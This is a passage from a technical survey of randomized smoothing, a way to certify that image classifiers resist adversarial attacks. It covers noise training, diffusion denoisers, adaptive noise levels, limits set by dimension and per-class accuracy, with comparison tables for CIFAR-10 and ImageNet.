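The last two rows of the table contradict Lin and colleagues' claim that their method preserves the formal guarantees of smoothing. Both rows are supposed to describe the smoothed classifier g built from a network trained without noise. With ordinary sampling, which runs the network on real noisy images, the correct class gets a certified majority for only 8.4% of images. With Laplace-bridged smoothing, the figure is 85.4%. For about three-quarters of the images, Laplace-bridged smoothing therefore certifies a majority that the actual votes do not show.

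The error probably comes from the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes, while noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The calculated scores are centred on the network's output for the clean image, so the method mostly reproduces the undefended network's label and does not account for the network's failure on noisy images. The Clopper–Pearson limit covers the random error from drawing 100,000 lists, but not the difference between those lists and real votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge, which applies when the spread of the scores is small. That bound leaves out the error of the linear step, and the radius does not account for it.

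The guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximate classifier either. The Neyman–Pearson proof compares how a single function f classifies noisy copies of the original image and of the altered one. Laplace-bridged smoothing makes a new linear approximation for every input, so it classifies the two images with different functions, and the formula for R doesn't cover that case. The method's radii are therefore estimates of robustness, and only attacks on the network could show how accurate they are.

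## Making the model accurate under noise: training, denoisers and noise fitted to the input

The proof behind Gaussian smoothing accepts any base classifier f, but the radius depends on how often f returns the right class on noisy copies. To certify a correct label out to radius r with the standard procedure, f must return that label on a share of at least Φ(r/σ) of the copies, which is 84% for a radius of σ and 97.7% for 2σ. Every certified image therefore pulls up the average accuracy of f under noise by at least that much, so

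certified accuracy at r ≤ (accuracy of f on noisy copies) / Φ(r/σ)

If f is right on half of all noisy copies, at most 59% of images can have a certified radius of at least σ, and at most 51% can have one of at least 2σ. Running f on more noisy copies of each image cannot raise these limits.

Ordinary networks do badly on noisy copies because the noise hides the cues they rely on. Many filters in a network's first layer compare neighbouring pixels. In a clean photograph, neighbours are usually almost equal, so a large difference marks an edge. If black and white differ by 1, noise with σ = 0.5 gives each of these differences a random error with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the filters respond as if there were strong edges everywhere.

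### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy is to train f on images with the same Gaussian noise, as Cohen and colleagues did. Let p(x + z) be the probability that f gives to the correct class on a noisy copy. Training lowers the average of −log p(x + z), and because −log is a convex function,

−log E[p(x + z)] ≤ E[−log p(x + z)]

The left side of the inequality is the loss of the averaged classifier, so training on noisy copies lowers an upper bound on that loss. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use this inequality in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* to explain why such training helps.

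Noise training looks only at the original image, not at the places an attacker could move it to. Hadi Salman and colleagues added those in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), with a method called SmoothAdv. At each training step, SmoothAdv searches a small l2 ball around x for the image x′ with the largest value of

−log( (1/m) × (p(x′ + z₁) + … + p(x′ + zₘ)) )

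and then trains f on noisy copies of x′. The attack averages over m noise draws before it takes the logarithm, so it targets the smoothed classifier and not a single noisy run. It uses probabilities because votes change in jumps and give no useful gradient. SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet.

Searching for x′ at every step makes training slow. *MACER* (2020) drops the attack and trains the model to increase the certified radius directly. It replaces vote shares with average probabilities, which gives the radius formula a gradient, so training can increase the radius on images that f already classifies correctly. *MACER* evaluates models by average certified radius, counting a misclassified image as zero. Gains on easy images can raise this average as much as correcting mistakes does. Raising the vote share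 of an easy image from 99% to 99.99% adds 1.39σ to its radius, about as much as raising the correct class's vote share to 92% on a misclassified image.

Another way to avoid the attack is to reward f for giving the same answer on every noisy copy. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) adds such a term to ordinary noise training, on the grounds that perfect consistency is enough to minimise the smoothed classifier's error under attack. In the form that later work uses, the extra loss is

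λ × (average divergence of each copy's prediction from the mean prediction) + η × (entropy of the mean prediction)

The λ term penalises disagreement between copies, and the η term penalises a mean prediction that spreads its probability over many classes. Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate both terms. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, noise training alone gave 57% ordinary accuracy and certified 37% of images at a radius of 1.0. Adding the consistency term lowered ordinary accuracy to 55% but raised the certified share to 44%.

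### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

All these methods require training a classifier specially for noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), also by Salman and colleagues, keeps an existing classifier and puts a denoiser before it:

f(x + z) = classifier(denoise(x + z))

The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as f, so it holds however badly the denoiser works. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares, which reduces the radius. Purification defences such as DiffPure also denoise the input, but they don't compute a radius.

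When a denoiser is trained to reproduce the clean pixels, the small errors it leaves can still change the label. Salman and colleagues got better results when they trained the denoiser so that the classifier made the same prediction on the denoised image as on the clean one. This requires gradients through the classifier. Certified accuracy was lower for an online service that only answers queries, where they had no gradients. Even with gradients, the method certified fewer images than training the classifier on noisy images did. It certified 56% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, against 61%, and 33% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, against 49%.

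### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Image generators already contained a better denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without training either. The only technical step was to match the noise added by the defense to the noise the diffusion model was trained to remove.

A diffusion model learns to denoise images of the form

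√α × x + √(1 − α) × (standard Gaussian noise)

where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation s without shrinking the image. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α turns its noise into √α × s, and this equals the √(1 − α) that the diffusion model expects when

s² = (1 − α)/α, or α = 1/(1 + s²)

The defender finds the step t with this α, rescales the noisy image and runs the denoiser for that step. These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so s is 2σ. Noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 therefore correspond to α = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

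When a diffusion model generates an image, it adds fresh noise after each of its hundreds of denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once on each noisy copy of the input and used its first estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. A single run also takes far less computation, which matters when a certificate needs 10,000 copies. The fresh noise may be the main problem with using many steps. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a sampler that adds no fresh noise raised a small classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

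On ImageNet the combination certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method. Part of the gain came from the diffusion model's training on a full range of noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured one classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

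Most of the gain on ImageNet probably came from the classifier, though, which had 305 million parameters, was trained on extra data and was 88.6% accurate on clean images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a classifier that was 81.35% accurate. Certified accuracy at 0.5 was then 61.0%, which is ten points lower and only four above the best earlier result.

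Extra data was less important on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues took a 36-million-parameter network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on denoised images. It certified 63.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for a fine-tuned transformer that had also been trained on a much larger dataset. The smaller dataset did not prevent the network from doing slightly better than the transformer at radii of 0.75 and 1.0.

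The diffusion denoiser did less well at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the model invents content under very strong noise. They also used fewer runs than earlier methods, which makes large radii harder to certify. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows only 3 dissenting votes in their 10,000 runs, but about 100 in the 100,000 runs that earlier methods used.

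### Repairing the denoiser's mistakes

The denoiser works by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Hedayatnia and colleagues write its output as

denoised image = x + s × (true noise − estimated noise)

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by s before it reaches the classifier. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the difference grows with the noise. Fine-tuning it on denoised images helps, but random noise seldom produces the worst errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead start from random noise, change it by one gradient step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. This resembles adversarial training, but it alters the noise rather than the image.

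On ImageNet, with an 87-million-parameter classifier, ordinary fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 62% to 68%, and the adversarial noise raised it to 74%. At a radius of 1.5, the corresponding accuracies were 40%, 49% and 56%. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, so its margin of error is up to about ten points.

Other methods use more computation on each copy. DensePure denoises a copy several times with different random numbers and takes a vote. *DiffSmooth* (2023) denoises once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little noise, and takes a vote over them. In tests by Lei and colleagues, a single denoising run certified 61.0% of ImageNet images at 0.5 and took under 4 minutes per image. DensePure with five votes certified 64.6% but took 52 minutes, while DiffSmooth with 15 votes certified 62.2% in under 6 minutes.

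Lei and colleagues instead merged the denoiser and the classifier. They showed a network the same image with the same noise draw at two slightly different strengths, and trained it to represent both versions alike while keeping different images apart. A chain of such pairs links very noisy images to clean ones. After fine-tuning with labels and a consistency term, the network classified a noisy copy in one pass, without producing a clean image. It certified 62.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with 10,000 runs, which took 6 seconds per image. A deeper version reached 64.0% with 100,000 runs, which took 1 minute 41 seconds per image, and clearly outperformed the diffusion denoisers at larger radii.

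### One noise level for every image

The defender still has to pick σ, however good f becomes. Finite sampling caps the radius at 3.2σ for 10,000 runs, so a small σ rules out large radii. A large σ makes images unrecognisable. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show this conflict. With σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, and certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 29.5% at a radius of 2.0, but ordinary accuracy fell to 60.0% and certified accuracy at 0.5 fell to 50.0%.

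Images differ in how much noise can be added before they become unrecognisable. A large, plain object may still be recognisable at σ = 1.0, while an image that depends on fine texture is unrecognisable at 0.5. The best approach would seem to be to try several noise levels on each image and keep the one with the largest certified radius.

That rule breaks the proof because it can pick different noise levels for nearby images. Suppose it picks σ = 0.5 for an image x, and f returns "panda" on 95% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.82. The certificate guarantees that "panda" would also win for an altered image x′ at a distance of 0.3 if the copies of x′ were also made with σ = 0.5. But the rule may pick σ = 0.25 for x′, and f may call most of those copies "gibbon". The certificate doesn't cover the vote at 0.25, so an attacker can look for images where the rule switches to a different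 σ.

A proof could try to allow for the change in σ, but in many dimensions even a slight change in σ greatly alters the distribution of the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.50 has an l2 length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. Noise with σ = 0.52 has a length of about 28.8. The two distributions of noisy copies overlap by only about 12%, so a worst-case classifier could treat them quite differently. Lyu and colleagues report that an earlier method with a valid proof of this kind could vary σ very little and gained little from it. Other methods store each tested image with a region around it in which σ may not change. This restores the guarantee, but the answer for one image then depends on which images were tested before it.

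### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, treat the choice of σ as a classification problem of its own. A smoothed classifier with fixed noise, the variance estimator, looks at the image and returns one of a few allowed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Because it is an ordinary smoothed classifier, it comes with a certified radius, Rσ, within which its choice cannot change. A different smoothed classifier then labels the image with the chosen noise and has its own radius, Rc. The final radius is

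R = min(Rσ, Rc)

For any attack smaller than R, the estimator still picks the same σ, so the label classifier uses the same noise as before and its usual certificate applies. Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, which keeps the total failure probability within α. Splitting the error this way lowers the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 in one typical case with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 runs.

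To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every allowed noise level, using only 100 runs, and record the radii. They give each level a weight proportional to e^radius. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets 71% of the weight. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, since a wrong choice would do little harm when the radii are so close. A consistency term widens Rσ. Without it, many images would have a robust label but a noise level that a small change to the image could alter.

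Prediction with a certificate took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a single noise level. Training required much more computation on ImageNet, where measuring the radii alone took 128 graphics processors 42 hours.

Dual Randomized Smoothing compares less favourably with fixed noise than the paper suggests. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii and none at 2.0, where fixed noise with σ = 1.0 certified 24.0%. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method, so a fine-tuned fixed-noise model might have been further ahead. The method's advantage is that a single system certifies some images at 2.0 without giving up most of its accuracy at small radii. A defender who knows the attack size in advance would do better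 with one well-chosen σ.

Multiscale, an earlier method, tries the largest noise level first and moves to smaller levels if it cannot certify a label. Dual Randomized Smoothing was 4.8 points better than Multiscale at 0.5 and 7 points better at 1.0, but 8.2 points worse at 2.0.

### Spending the noise in several steps

Lyu and colleagues let the computation adapt to the image without certifying that the adaptation stays the same. In their method, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, every step sees the image only through fresh Gaussian noise, and later steps may depend on the noisy results of earlier ones in any way. For steps with noise σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the radius is

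R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2 × √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …))

Two steps with noise of 0.707 each count as one step with noise of 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies would give the same total, so adapting the second step to the first requires no extra noise. The naive rule fails because it uses the clean image to choose σ. Here, each step can use only information that has already passed through noise, and the formula already accounts for that information.

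Lyu and colleagues use two steps. The first adds noise to the image and computes a mask, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The second multiplies the image by the mask, adds fresh noise and passes a weighted average of both noisy versions to the classifier. If the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, hiding pixels reduces the largest possible total change, so the second step needs less noise. With a mask that keeps a tenth of the pixels, it needs 32% as much.

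This works against l-infinity attacks but not l2 attacks, because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that remain visible. It also requires images with parts that can be hidden. It worked best for deciding whether a person's mouth is open in an uncentred photograph of a face. On that task, at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at an l-infinity size of 0.004 (about one brightness level) rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ordinary ImageNet images, the largest gain was 1.6 points. The extra step doubled the time per image.

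Shpilevskiy and colleagues extend the idea to l2 attacks by applying the same accounting to a diffusion model. They start from pure noise and denoise in 20 steps, each of which pulls the picture slightly towards the real input. Each pull reveals a little about the input, so they keep a running total for every pixel and stop the pulling when it reaches the amount that one-step smoothing with noise σ would have revealed. The usual radius formula then applies.

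They tested 250 ImageNet images at high noise and measured the share that the procedure classified correctly and could certify at some radius above zero. With five votes per noisy run, this share was 46.8% at σ = 1.5, compared with 38.4% for the one-shot denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. At σ = 1.0 it was 60.4%, slightly below the one-shot denoiser's 62.0%. Gradual denoising keeps more detail when the noise is strong, but it can produce the wrong picture. In their example, a blurry dog may turn into a sharp cat.

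### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at fixed l2 radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks models with extra training data, including large pretrained classifiers. Sizes are in millions of parameters, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second. Most figures up to 2022 come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, which also includes an ensemble method that averages several noise-trained networks.

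| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 2; 26 |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 67.4 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 2; 26 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data, 2019 | 74.9* | 51.9* | – | – | – | 2 |
| *MACER*, 2020 | 71.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 2; 26 |
| Consistency term, 2020 | 68.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 2; 26 |
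| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 56.0 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 14.0 | – | 2; 26, plus denoiser |
| Ensemble, 2021 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 28.6 | several networks |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, nothing retrained | 76.7* | 45.3* | 71.1* | 54.3* | 29.5* | 137; 857 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, small fine-tuned classifier | 76.7 | 49.5 | – | – | – | 86 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | one transformer |
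| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 | 54.6 | 74.0* | 64.0* | 40.0* | 52; 639 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 57.5* | 34.2* | 60.6* | 48.0* | 17.0* | 139; 883 |

Every row except the one for Sun and colleagues overstates what a single model can achieve, because each figure comes from whichever σ did best at that radius. For example, no single model from Carlini and colleagues certifies both 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2.0. The test sets also range from 100 ImageNet images for Hedayatnia and colleagues to 1,000 for Carlini and colleagues, so the three-point gap between those two at radius 0.5 means little.

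On ImageNet, the best figures rose by more than 20 points at every radius in the table, with models more than 20 times as large. On CIFAR-10, better training of a small network had already produced much of the improvement by 2020. The 2026 results described earlier do not change these findings, because Dhar and colleagues certified fewer ImageNet images at radius 0.5 than the best methods in the table, and the higher CIFAR-10 figures of Lin and colleagues lack a valid guarantee.

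Smoothing also has alternatives that need no noise. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up a deterministic kind of certificate, objects first that an error rate of even 0.1% per certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it would take many more runs. Lowering it in fact adds few runs, because the largest possible radius barely depends on the error rate. The second objection is that smoothing already takes many runs, and this has become more serious with large denoisers. In the timings by Lei and colleagues, one run of the diffusion denoiser and its classifier took about 29 times as long as one run of a noise-trained network.

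## Other kinds of perturbation and the limits set by dimension

The certificates in the last two sections mostly cover attacks of bounded l2 length. Attacks that repaint a few pixels, or shift every pixel by a few brightness levels, call for different norms, and the obvious way to certify against them is to change the noise. This works for l1 and l0. It fails on large images for l-infinity, the most common norm in attack research, and three papers from 2020 explain why.

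### Matching the noise to the norm

Uniform noise is the easiest case to follow. Suppose the defender adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to every input value. The noisy copies then fill a cube around the image evenly. An attack moves the cube, and the part of the old cube that lies outside the new one is at most

(total absolute change) / (2λ)

of its volume. No class can lose a larger share of the votes than that. A class with a share pA above one half therefore keeps its majority as long as the l1 size of the attack is below 2λ × (pA − ½).

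*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) collects and derives such formulas for more than a dozen kinds of noise. The table gives the most common ones, where d is the number of input values.

| Norm of the attack | Noise | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | Laplace, width λ | −λ × log(2 × (1 − pA)) |
| l1 | uniform from −λ to λ | 2λ × (pA − ½) |
| l2 | Gaussian, standard deviation σ | σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) |
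| l-infinity | Gaussian, standard deviation σ | σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) / √d |

At a standard deviation of 1, a vote share of 80% gives an l1 radius of 1.04 with uniform noise and 0.65 with Laplace noise. At 99%, Laplace noise gives the larger radius, 2.77 compared with 1.70, because the uniform radius can never exceed λ.

Uniform noise raised certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 2.0 from 26% to 42% on ImageNet and from 16% to 43% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues attribute more of this gain to training than to the formula. Their convolutional networks learned to classify images with uniform noise more accurately than images with Laplace or Gaussian noise of the same strength, while a fully connected network did equally well with all three. The advantage disappeared when they applied a fixed rotation that mixed the noise across pixels. The noise that is best in theory may therefore not be the best for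 a given network.

They also worked out the best shape of noise for each norm, at least for predictions whose vote share is barely above one half. When a region of noise moves a short distance, the volume it leaves behind is the distance times the area of the region's shadow in that direction. The best region keeps this volume small even for the worst permitted attack. These best regions are Wulff crystals, which physicists have studied since 1901 because real crystals settle into these shapes. The shape is a ball for l2 attacks and a cube for l1 attacks.

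For l-infinity attacks, the right shape for the noise is a many-sided solid fairly close to a ball, even though the permitted attacks form a cube. Gaussian noise is spread evenly in all directions, so it is already a good choice for these attacks.

### Hiding pixels

An l0 attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so adding moderate noise to that pixel does not disguise the change. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d and marks the rest as missing. If the attacker has changed m pixels, any copy that keeps none of them is the same for the original and the altered image. Only the other copies can change their vote, and their share is

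Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. The label is safe if pA − Δ is above one half. On MNIST with 45 of 784 pixels kept, an attack on 8 pixels affects 38% of the copies, so the top class needs 88% of the votes.

With this setting the classifier was 96.7% accurate and the median certificate covered 8 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the best median was 7 pixels, at 78% accuracy, compared with 93% for the same network without the defence. On ImageNet the best median was 16 pixels, at 61% accuracy, compared with 76% without the defence. In an actual attack on MNIST, the attacker had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence.

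*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) instead uses discrete noise, which replaces a pixel with a random other value rather than hiding it. The median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute the gap between the two methods to the fact that hidden pixels are marked as hidden, so the network can rely on the rest, while random replacements are not marked. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) uses no randomness and gave better certificates than pixel hiding at most attack sizes on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures.

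### The square-root loss

An l2 certificate of radius R covers l-infinity attacks only up to radius R/√d, where d is the input dimension. This conversion made PixelDP very weak against l-infinity attacks, and the tight Gaussian certificate still loses the factor of √d.

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R divided by the square root of 150,528, or R/388. The best methods reach R = 1 for about half of ImageNet images or somewhat more, which guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.0026, or two thirds of one brightness level. Research on attacks usually allows changes of 8 levels, or 8/255 = 0.031, which would require an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 runs per image, sampling alone caps the radius at 3.81σ, so the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, and no network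 could recognise much in images that noisy.

The loss is smaller when the attacker can change only a few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the features of network traffic that an attacker controls directly. An l2 radius of 0.05 then covers l-infinity changes of 0.010 to 0.013, which implies only about 15 to 25 such features. These changes are still smaller than the smallest attack in the paper's threat model, which is 0.05. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still described l-infinity radii for images as inherently small.

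### Why different noise does not help

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, ruled out most of the natural replacements for Gaussian noise with a short argument. They assume that the noise is symmetric and independent at every input value, with standard deviation σ. A base classifier might add up all d input values and return "panda" if the total is low and "gibbon" if it is high. The noise partly cancels in the total, giving it a standard deviation of only σ × √d, while an attacker who shifts every value by c moves the total by c × d. The attacker can therefore change the prediction once c is roughly σ/√d, whatever the shape of the noise.

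The exact limit on the l-infinity radius, when the top class has at least half the votes, is

σ / (2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

For vote shares of 0.8 and 0.1, this limit is 1.91σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.06σ/√d, so even the best independent noise could not double the radius. The limit is looser for very confident predictions, but Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter one for those predictions that covers a family of noise distributions including Gaussian, Laplace and uniform. Uniform noise performs very poorly in l-infinity, where its radius stays below 3.46σ/d, or about 0.00002σ for the ImageNet-sized image.

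*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers any noise distribution, including those in which the noise at different pixels is not independent. It requires only that the noise protect every base classifier whose top class leads by more than some margin δ. The noisy copies of the original and the altered image must then be so alike that no test can tell them apart by more than δ, since a classifier built on such a test would otherwise be unprotected. An l-infinity attacker of size c can move the image by an l2 distance of about c × √d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must be wide enough to hide the move in each of them. Adding up these widths with Pythagoras' theorem shows that the variance at 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to c² × d.

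For an ImageNet-sized image, an attack size of 8/255 and a lead of one half, the theorem requires typical noise of at least 0.61 per value. Some networks still work with that much noise, so the theorem alone does not rule out the defence at this size. Its constants are loose, however, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 18 for the same guarantee with two classes. Both figures double whenever the number of input values quadruples.

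Yang and colleagues also let the noise vary from image to image in any way, but they require that for any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some classifier can still tell them apart despite the noise. The largest l-infinity radius is then still of order 1/√d, and the largest l1 and l2 radii are at most a constant, however large the image. The theorem is about two classes, but it also applies to existing certificates because they use only the top two classes.

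These limits apply to what a defender can prove from vote shares alone. Like the tight l2 radius, they describe the least robust classifier with those shares, so a real smoothed network may be more robust in l-infinity than these limits suggest.

### Using more than the vote share

The limits therefore do not apply to a defender who measures something else about the base classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the slope of the vote share, which is how fast the share changes as the image moves. The worst-case half-space has the steepest slope possible for its share. If the measured slope is gentler, the defender can exclude the half-space and certify a larger region. In the one-dimensional example of Cohen and colleagues, where the certified radius was 0.1 although no attack could succeed, the slope at the input is zero. More measurements take more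 computation, though, and Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that computes many such quantities and takes 100 times as long.

Measuring the vote under a second kind of noise provides further information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* and prove that the l2 radius can then grow in proportion to √d, under assumptions they call mild. That growth would exactly cancel the square-root loss. The result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which covers a single vote share. In experiments the method certified larger l2 radii than existing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but these gains are far from enough to reach a radius of 12. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives a general theoretical argument for the approach, separating the noise used to gather information from the noise used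 for smoothing.

### Reducing the dimension

To ease the limits set by the dimension d, the defender can try to reduce it. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep only the part of each image that lies in the directions in which the training images vary most, then add noise. The part of an attack outside those directions never reaches the classifier, so it can be any size. The certificate covers every attack whose part within them has an l2 length of at most R. This removes a real weakness, since the paper's attacks could fool ordinary classifiers using only directions that contribute nothing to accuracy.

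They measure success by the volume of the certified region, which grew by many orders of magnitude. Volume exaggerates the improvement in high dimensions. Increasing a ball's radius by 1% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. The radius is still R in the directions that remain. An l-infinity attacker can brighten every pixel equally, and that change probably lies almost entirely in those directions, because overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ. The square-root loss against that attack is as large as before.

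*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits the image into two smaller ones, with m and n values, and smooths each separately. The upper limit on the radius then falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. With equal halves, the limit is 2.8 times as large, but it still shrinks as 1/√d as images grow. Despite its name, this method is unrelated to that of Sun and colleagues.

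A defender might also discard noisy copies that could not be real inputs, or on which the base classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then give a false certificate. If the filter keeps a tenth of the copies and "panda" wins 90% of those, the proof applies to the 9% of all copies that are both kept and labelled "panda", rather than to the 90%.

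The simplest counterexample has one input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1, which get one label, and those above 1, which get the other. At an input of −0.1, the first label wins 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Using shares of all copies (18.4% and 13.6%) gives the correct radius of 0.1. Label changes also occurred inside such false radii for a filter that other researchers had released.

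The ordinary formula remains valid if the set of permitted copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other sets, the defender can use shares of all copies, as in the example, or a Rényi bound if the spread of the surviving noise is controlled. The limit set by dimension still applies, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers image-dependent noise, including filtered noise.

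### Some classes lose far more than others

Even in l2, where the certificate works, the noise does not affect every class's accuracy equally. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, smoothed the networks with the same noise and measured accuracy for each class.

| Noise σ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | Mean certified radius (errors count as zero) |
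|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 |

The network's accuracy fell most on cats, from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, where it still recognised 68% of ships.

Suppose the base classifier assigns a class to a ball-shaped region of radius r. Noisy copies of an image at the centre lie about σ × √d away from it. Once that distance exceeds r, most of the copies fall outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier no longer returns the class anywhere. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, this happens at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. But smoothing leaves the boundary of a half-space unchanged. Smoothing therefore shrinks the regions of compact classes and enlarges those of classes that spread outwards.

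Training on noise has the opposite effect, because it stretches the compact regions. Without such training, the imbalance between classes is extreme. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero and one had 98%, so the network was putting almost every noisy image into the same class. But the two effects do not cancel. Training on 10 noisy copies of each image at a time instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.00. With 50 copies, the worst class's accuracy was lower than with one copy at most noise levels. A certified accuracy for the whole test set does not show these differences between classes, so a defender who cares about one class, such as pedestrians, has to measure it separately.

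### Changes that no norm describes well

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive perturbations. Many ordinary changes to an image are very large when measured this way. If a 224-by-224 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 672 values by the full range, an l2 distance of 26. The largest radius in any of the ImageNet results above is 3. A small rotation has the same effect at every edge in an image. Researchers have built separate certificates for rotations and similar transformations, but the designer has to specify the transformation in advance.

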